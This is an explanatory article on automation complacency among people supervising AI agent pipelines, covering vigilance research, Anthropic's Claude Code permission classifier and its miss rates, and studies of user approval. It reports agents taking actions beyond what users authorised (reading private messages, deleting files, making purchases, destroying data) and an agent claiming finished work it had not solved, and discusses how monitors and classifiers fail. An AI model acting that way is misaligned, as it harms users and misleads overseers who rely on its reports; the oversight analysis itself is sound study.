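# Independent checks, evidence trails and confidence scores as defences against automation complacency in AI agent pipelines

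## What is automation complacency, and why does it matter in agent pipelines?

Automation complacency occurs when people who supervise an automated system check it less, typically after it has been reliable. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and control rooms, where people watch equipment that nearly always works. It may also affect people who supervise AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as search, code or a browser. An organisation can connect several agents so that each works on the others' output, and have a person approve the final result. If that person checks less as the agents improve, each remaining error is more likely to get through, even as the total number of errors falls.

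### A wrong figure on its way to approval

Suppose a housing association wants to know what it would cost to replace the gas boilers in its 1,400 houses with heat pumps. A search agent finds a survey that gives median installation costs of £12,500 for a house and £8,200 for a flat. It copies the £8,200 into its notes and labels it "median cost per home". An analysis agent multiplies this by 1,400 and gets about £11.5 million. A writing agent turns the result into a clear paragraph with a chart. A manager reads the report, finds nothing odd in it and approves it, although the total should have been £17.5 million.

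This arrangement is an agent pipeline, a sequence of agents and programs in which each stage works on the output of earlier stages. A handoff is the point where one stage passes its output to the next. The word "flat" had dropped out by the first handoff. Nothing malfunctioned after that, since the multiplication is correct and the prose reports the result accurately. The analysis agent had only the notes, so it couldn't tell that the number belonged to another kind of dwelling. The manager has only the finished report, so he can't tell either unless he opens the survey. The error is also harder to notice because £8,200 is a believable price, whereas almost anyone would have questioned £82.

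A checkpoint is a point in the pipeline that work cannot pass until a checker, which may be a program, a model or a person, has made a specified check. The manager's approval is a human gate, a checkpoint at which a person must decide before work continues. The software can hold the report until he clicks "approve", but it cannot control what he does before then. The pipeline treats his approval the same way whether he spent an hour with the survey or ten seconds with the summary.

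### Complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Researchers have separate names for the different ways the manager could miss the figure. He is complacent if he has stopped opening the sources after forty earlier reports turned out fine. Automation bias affects the decision itself, when a person accepts an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The manager would show it if he opened the survey, saw £12,500 in the row for houses, and still let £11.5 million stand because he assumed the agents had their reasons. People also detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor, which is called the vigilance decrement. The manager would show this if he missed the error in the fifteenth report of the morning but would have caught it in the first.

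Complacency and automation bias overlap, since someone who fails to act because no alarm sounded has often not been looking either. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated them by the kind of failure people met after a long run of correct automation. In their account, incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice brings out complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, regard the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful in pipeline design, because putting the survey's table next to the claim should help a manager who has stopped looking things up, but will do much less for one who sees the discrepancy and defers to the agents anyway.

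The oldest of this research is on the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips as their watch went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a hand move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional longer jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

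The same chapter gives an explanation relevant to people who approve reports. In many of these experiments, the watchers could still tell a signal from the background as well as before, but they became more reluctant to report one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, where the signals are faint, the events come fast or the watcher must hold a standard in memory. Mackworth also found that a break after the first half hour restored performance. No such quick remedy is on record for complacency, which builds up with experience of a system and would presumably persist after a break.

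### The experiment on constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. Their main task was to keep a moving target centred by hand and manage fuel levels, while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures.

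*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory, describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at the high reliability level and 9 (56.25%) at the low level. When it caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. After the fourth block, participants whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of these missed faults, while the detection rate of those whose routine had constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did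 not reach the other group's level.

The experimenters had told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but this warning was not enough. They had also given both groups the same instruction to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, which probably lowered detection overall but can't explain the gap between the groups.

Competition for attention seems to explain much of automation complacency. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the gauges to monitor, they detected faults very efficiently, and the pattern of the automation's reliability made no difference. A manager who approves reports between meetings is more like the participants who had three tasks.

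Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automated routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than people whose routine caught 56.25%. This surprised the experimenters and fits the usual account of complacency less well than their other results. Constant reliability made people complacent, but the level of reliability had no detectable effect. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A routine that misses one fault in eight is also much less reliable than the nearly faultless systems that people worry about. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this. The experiment is good evidence that people stop watching steady automation, but weak evidence that they watch it less as it becomes more reliable.

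A report is also harder to monitor than a gauge. In the simulator, anyone who looked at the right dial could see the fault. In the housing association's report, the incorrect £11.5 million looks no more suspicious than £17.5 million would, and the manager has to find another document to discover the error. People may therefore check agents less than they check gauges, but only measurements of people using today's agents can show how much less.

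Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both naive and expert participants and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That last claim is strong, and some kinds of training may work better than those tried by 2010. Even so, these findings give reason to doubt the easiest responses to an error like the £8,200 one, which are to send the manager on a course or to ask a colleague to approve the report alongside him.

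### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that the difficulty lies in the job itself. Her subject was industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails. Taking over is the hard part because something has usually gone wrong by then, and the unusual actions required demand more skill than an ordinary day's work.

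Automation removes the practice that would maintain this skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after long enough spent only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve well what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

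Bainbridge also saw problems with asking people to monitor automation. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it is doing the job properly. A person can't follow a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. The classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them keep a log, but this doesn't work well either. Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

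Much of this carries over to the manager. If he used to prepare such estimates himself, he would know roughly what a heat pump costs in a house, and £8,200 would have bothered him. After some years of approving estimates made by other people and then by agents, he may no longer be sure, and a successor who has never prepared one has nothing to compare it with. Bainbridge supported her argument with studies of operators but did not measure how fast skill fades, and how much skill AI users are losing now is an empirical question. Her points about speed apply less to the manager. A chemical process may leave the operator only minutes, whereas a report can usually wait until tomorrow, so the manager has time to check it if he thinks that worthwhile.

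### Why checking less can be reasonable

Often he will have good grounds for thinking that it isn't. Write *p* for the probability that a report contains a serious error, *d* for the catch rate (the share of the errors put before a checker that it detects), *L* for the loss that he avoids by catching an error, and *c* for the cost of a check. Then a check pays on average only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

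Suppose the manager takes 30 minutes to trace the main figures in a report, catches 80% of errors when he does, and needs 20 hours to clear up any error he misses. If one report in ten is wrong, each 30-minute check saves him 96 minutes on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, it saves him less than 10. He breaks even at about one error in 32 reports. Once errors are rarer than that, a manager who stops checking is using his own time sensibly, and telling him to be more vigilant amounts to asking him to spend more time on checks than they save him.

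One problem is that *L* includes only his share of the loss. If the wrong budget does £500,000 of damage to the association and its tenants, a check with the same catch rate is worth £400 to them even at one error in a thousand reports, far more than the cost of half an hour of a manager's time. His estimate of *p* is also unreliable. He learns how often the agents are wrong from the errors that come to light, and fewer come to light once he stops looking, so the agents can seem to be improving even if their error rate hasn't changed.

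There is also some evidence that checking less is not always the best policy, even on a narrow count of costs. The model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way. This result may not hold for reports, because glancing at a gauge takes a moment and tracing a claim through a pipeline may take half an hour. Still, the claim that checking less was rational needs an argument in each case, with the costs written down.

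### Three defences in the structure of the pipeline

Since warnings and experience do so little, and the individual's incentives may discourage checking, the alternative is to change the pipeline. An independent checkpoint guards against lapses of attention because it checks every report, for instance by reopening the survey and comparing the £8,200 with the row for houses. A provenance chain, a record that links a claim or action back through every step to the evidence it came from, makes checking faster. With one, the manager could trace the £11.5 million to the survey's table in a minute or so. Confidence scores help people find rare errors by estimating how likely each output is to be right. Routing uses a score or rule to decide which outputs go to a person and which pass without one, so the manager's limited time goes to the reports most likely to be wrong.

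## How closely do people check AI agents now?

When an agent asks permission for one command after another, people seem to check very little. In a test published in August 2026, fewer than one person in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. The AI company Anthropic ran the test on users of its own agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

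### Anthropic's test with a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The planted command was a seeded error, a known error placed among real work to measure whether checkers find it.

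The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked the remaining 110, about one in ten.

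People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with both the vigilance decrement and complacency, since people also learn from 50 harmless prompts to expect more of the same. Some of the decline could also come from differences between people, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic did not report how many testers saw a dangerous command that late, or whether the timing was randomized.

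Even if everyone had done as well as the testers did at the start of a session, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Tiredness within a session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that the classifier would become the default. Weeks earlier, according to the developer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told a conference audience that the main risks were far lower with the classifier than with the average human reviewer. The figures may still be right, but a replication by someone with no commercial interest in the result would be valuable. The announcement also omits how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test.

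The testers were also paid to finish an exercise, so they had less at stake than developers working on their own systems, who may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, so it is hard to say whether the real figure is higher or lower than 13.6%, or by how much.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions where the classifier decided. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

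### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93%. The company suggests that a rate this high means many users are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the rate doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for harmless commands, which users should approve.

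An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt refuses that one and 29 others that she would rather handle differently. Her colleague refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of their prompts, but she always stops the dangerous command, while he has a 3% chance of stopping it. Seeded errors can distinguish the two developers because whoever planted the errors knows which prompts should be refused. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may now propose fewer things worth refusing.

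The 97% rate also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts, so it may hardly include those who check least. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

People probably also pay less attention when dangerous commands are rare. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected more than 40,000 runs of a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, and players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose, because the commands differed and the players were volunteers who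 had sought out a game about agent security. Still, it suggests that many people who approve a dangerous command at work would recognise it if they were looking for one.

Claude Code can write out a plan and ask for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Perhaps users pay more attention when they review a whole piece of work, because they are already thinking about what they want. A request to run one command covers only a fragment of the work and often interrupts them while they are doing something else.

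However, plans also give people more to object to. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, has changed her mind or just wants a revision. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, perfectly attentive users would produce exactly these figures. The rejections are good evidence that people read many of the plans, but not that they would notice a harmful step in one. To compare how well people check plans and single commands, researchers would have to plant the same mistake in both and measure how often people catch it. Anthropic planted mistakes only in commands. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent later does something the plan never mentioned.

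### Approval, automatic review and rules written in advance

People who approve prompts without checking them might do better to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the tasks required. In these, the assistant read private messages and bank transactions, permanently deleted an old timesheet, posted publicly that the user was travelling, bought a lounge pass and travel insurance, and rang the airport to confirm a flight.

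One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and sending ten to the person. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Rules written in advance |
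|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Overreaching actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between rules and automatic review was about 15 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

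Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they usually approved the action. Both of the day's private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them without hindering the tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but they also stopped 11 that the tasks required.

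Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved so much. People with strong objections may have chosen "never", leaving the more permissive ones to answer prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers blocked less overreach overall, even counting the actions that their rules stopped automatically. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the study did not test this. Feeling in control was no guide to protection, since ratings of control were high in all three groups and did not reliably differ.

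Automatic review blocked none of the seven overreaching actions by itself, because the model sent them all to the person. It removed almost half the prompts, and most of those that remained deserved a refusal. People still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, no less than the group that faced all 18 prompts. In a session this short, cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful.

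Some approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant ring the airport, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the group approved 66 of 204 overreaching actions, or 32%. The money and messages were imaginary, and people might guard their own more closely. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. But among the 94 people originally recruited and randomised, the gap between rules and approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

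### Fatigue from too many prompts

Developers often describe being worn down by the number of permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

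These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate their care. Their attention is also selective. Some 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to ration effort as long as dangerous requests look unusual.

Many people avoid the burden by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically. The reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because they don't cover the times it went well.

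The obvious remedy for fatigue is to prompt people less often, and only about actions that matter. Anthropic recommends something like this. It leaves routine commands to the classifier but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may do better at a few deliberate reviews than at a stream of prompts, but the company's test measured only how they handled the stream. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. If a tool learns what to approve from a tired user's clicks, it will keep approving the kinds of actions she approved without paying attention.

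### Prompts that do not show consequences

Even a well-rested user can't judge an action whose effects are hidden. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. A simple change can also look complicated. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked a user to approve a shell script full of conditions and search patterns that only replaced one word in one file. Both prompts show the command, but the user needs to know what it will do to the files.

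Neither more attention nor fewer prompts of the same kind would solve this. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes aside and lists the files modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then accept or discard the changes at the end. YoloFS still prompts the user before sensitive reads, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary set-up and matched its success rate. These results don't show whether people catch more errors when they review such a list.

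Showing people more information can also add to their fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes skip an agent's displayed reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, tiredness or too much information. A clear prompt does not guarantee a refusal either. Yan's prompts stated the amount, the recipient or the data in plain language, but 12 of the 34 people who approved each action still let the assistant read private messages. They knew what it was about to do, so either they did not mind or they did not consider whether the task required it.

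### Lack of expertise

Some errors are visible only to people who know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks provided. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

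In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often of the wrong kind. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this defect, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

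Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so practice in delegating to agents apparently does not teach people to find the agents' mistakes. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people who only supervise lose the skills they need to supervise well.

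The remedy here is to send the work to someone who understands it, or to give the reviewer a test for the requirement most likely to fail. But even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects, and knowledge helps little if a reviewer sees no reason to apply it. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from just six people, so it suggests only weakly that one success can be enough to make a reviewer less careful.

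Unlike a developer who clicks through commands, the housing association's manager approves a few finished reports, so fewer approval prompts would do little for him. He needs to see where the unit cost came from, or to know enough about heat pumps to doubt it.

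## How does an independent checkpoint work, and does it reduce failures?

An independent checkpoint holds work back until a checker has compared it with something other than the report from the stage that produced it. Its designer must decide where it goes in the pipeline, what triggers it, what evidence the checker receives, what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. A mistake in any of these decisions can result in a checkpoint that runs every time but misses the errors it was meant to catch.

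Some evidence suggests that checkpoints help. In an experiment on AI research pipelines, a design that combined human gates with fixed code for the calculations had failures in 16% of runs, compared with 72% for a design without them. The difference overstates how much the work itself improved, because people in the first design could refuse to publish a flawed study, and refusals did not count as failures.

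### Where the checkpoint stands and what triggers it

A pipeline with only one checkpoint should have it just before the first irreversible action. The housing association can correct its report at any time, but once it has signed a contract based on an £11.5 million budget, a correction becomes expensive. A check just before the signature can catch errors from every earlier stage.

Earlier checks take less work. Right after the first handoff, a checker compares one number with one table, while a checker of the finished report has to trace the number back to its source. But an early check can't catch errors introduced later, so the final check is still necessary.

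Sometimes the designer can make an action reversible so that the check can come afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares ways of approving coding agents' commands, uses a test set-up that rolls back a blocked command and returns the reason to the agent. Rollback works for files, but not for payments or emails.

The trigger for a checkpoint should be an event that software can detect, such as a payment above £10,000 or a report leaving the pipeline. A checkpoint that relies on the manager remembering to ask for it, or on the agent noticing that its work needs checking, will tend to fail when they are overconfident. A trigger can also be too narrow. A rule that runs whenever an agent uses a "delete" command does nothing if the agent removes the same records by editing the file that holds them. Where possible, the trigger should depend on what an action does, whichever tool the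 agent uses.

### What the checker receives and what counts as a pass

The checker needs evidence that would look different if the work were wrong. For the £8,200, that evidence is the survey's table. Two checkers with only the search agent's notes would both miss the mistake, which makes it a shared error.

More evidence doesn't always help a checker. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that even when a system includes the right logs, the decisive event can be hard to find among thousands of lines. Withholding some information can also help, because a checker who hasn't read the agent's argument for its answer can't be swayed by it. Similarly, a researcher who approves a study's method before seeing the results can't choose the method that gives the results they prefer.

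A useful pass criterion is specific enough that some work will fail it. A checker asked "Is this report sound?" will tend to say yes. A better question is "Does the unit cost match the survey's row for the same type of dwelling?", because anyone can look up the answer, which for the boiler report is no. Jarmak recommends starting with the claims that matter if they are wrong and asking what could disprove each one. For a change to a database, this might mean testing both the change and its reversal on representative data.

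An agent's claim that it has finished should not count as a pass. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside test. A pass should also apply only to the version the checker examined, so if the writing agent revises the report afterwards, the new version needs its own check.

### Gates that the system enforces

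When work fails a check, the software can stop it, send it back with a reason, or attach a warning and carry on. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the work, from an effective gate, whose decision controls what the software does next. A margin comment asking someone to check the unit cost is advisory. Telling an agent not to delete anything is also weak protection, because the agent can still delete things unless it loses access to the delete function.

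A human approval step guarantees only that a change waits for a person's decision. On Jarmak's own website, agents cannot publish a page or write to the live database, and every change goes to a person as a list of differences to accept or reject. Jarmak points out that this arrangement provides no evidence that the change is correct, and that an easy-to-approve change can look much like a verified one.

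A program that compares the unit cost with the survey ensures that the pipeline waits and that the comparison is made, but it checks only what someone thought to specify.

When a checkpoint passes a case to a person, Jarmak's requirements for the message include a named person who decides, the evidence for the concern, the available verdicts, the work on hold and the event that restarts it. Without these, the message may go unread or the work may stay on hold indefinitely. People also need a way to bypass the checkpoint in an emergency, with a record of who used it and why. If exceptions aren't recorded, people can skip the checkpoint whenever they are under pressure to finish.

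An organisation can't tell from a diagram whether a checkpoint still works. The simplest test is to reject a harmless piece of work and see whether it goes ahead anyway.

### A program as the checker

Jarmak would give each check to the simplest checker that can do it. Fixed rules would catch exact violations, models would make judgements that need context, and people would give the final verdict. Jarmak acknowledges that this order is a convention from one practitioner's account, and no independent measurements support it. But starting with fixed rules is sensible because they apply the same test every time.

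The most familiar example is a test suite, which runs software on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the software behaved correctly on those inputs. The silent defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues had all passed the automatic checks. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

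A proof checker is much stricter. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, confirms that every step of a proof follows from the stated assumptions, but it can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. Mei and Douglas (2026) give an example in *Beyond LLM Judge* from their work translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard mathematical reference, into Lean.

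The example concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the points in the complex plane where the function equals zero. The reference lists the zeros in one quarter of the plane by their distance from the origin, and gives a formula for roughly where the later ones lie. The Lean version instead assumed that every zero in that quarter could be listed in order of increasing real part (the horizontal coordinate). No such list exists, because the function has zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like, so there is always another zero that should come before the first one listed.

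The theorem's assumptions therefore contradicted each other. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid and Lean accepted it, but it showed nothing about Fresnel integrals. Every model that judged the translation also accepted it.

A second program found the mistake by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. The proof still worked, so it had never depended on the conclusion. The boiler report has a similar weakness, since a program that checked only its multiplication would pass it.

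Mei and Douglas also found a case where the translation was faithful but the original statement was false. It claimed that, for any function *f* of a certain kind, there is a constant *C* such that

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ *f*⁽ᵏ⁾(0)*z*ᵏ / (*k*! *f*(0))| ≤ *C*|*z*|ᵐ⁺¹

for every whole number *m* and every *z* with |*z*| ≤ 1. For *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ and *m* = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*|, so *C* would have to be at least 1/|*z*|. That grows without limit as *z* approaches zero, and no constant is large enough. A program that tried actual numbers caught the error. The model judges missed it, but their task was to decide whether the translation matched the original, and it did. Their pass criterion did not cover this kind of error.

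Mei and Douglas tested their combination of model and program checks on 471 statements, of which 289 were wrong. The combination accepted five of the wrong statements, while the model GPT-5.5, judging each statement once, accepted 28. The combination also wrongly flagged 82 of the 182 correct statements, compared with 32 for GPT-5.5 alone. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the statements came from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed it. On 204 wrong statements from an outside collection of undergraduate mathematics, the combination accepted 14 and GPT-5.5 accepted 26.

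### A separate model as the checker

Claude Code's permission classifier is a model that replaces the person at the permission prompt. Anthropic published its design and error rates in March 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the mode that uses this classifier is the default starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283.

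Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows actions that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review those edits in the version control history. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the folder and the launch of other agents go to the classifier. Exempting project files is reasonable where edits are easy to reverse, but it replaces an enforced check with one that depends on somebody looking at the history.

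The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest unauthorised actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

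With this design, if a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. In the housing association's pipeline, the classifier would have the manager's request and the multiplication by £8,200, but not the survey. It might stop an agent from publishing the report on a public website, but it couldn't check the price.

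Anthropic has since given the classifier more evidence for certain decisions. By August, it received the current state of the user's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checked whether code was being uploaded to a public or a private destination, because the upload command alone may not show which.

Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The first of its two stages makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information, reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.

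When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead. Because this rule counts only blocks, a session in which the classifier wrongly allows everything is never handed to a person. A person who takes over sees the same kind of prompts as Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

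The classifier also works at handoffs between agents. When one agent delegates a task, its instruction replaces the user's request in the second agent's record, so everything in the instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request, and can refuse it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions but can only attach a warning to the results.

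Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

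The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because frequent false alarms would make long tasks impractical. It described 17% as "the honest number".

The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

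In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

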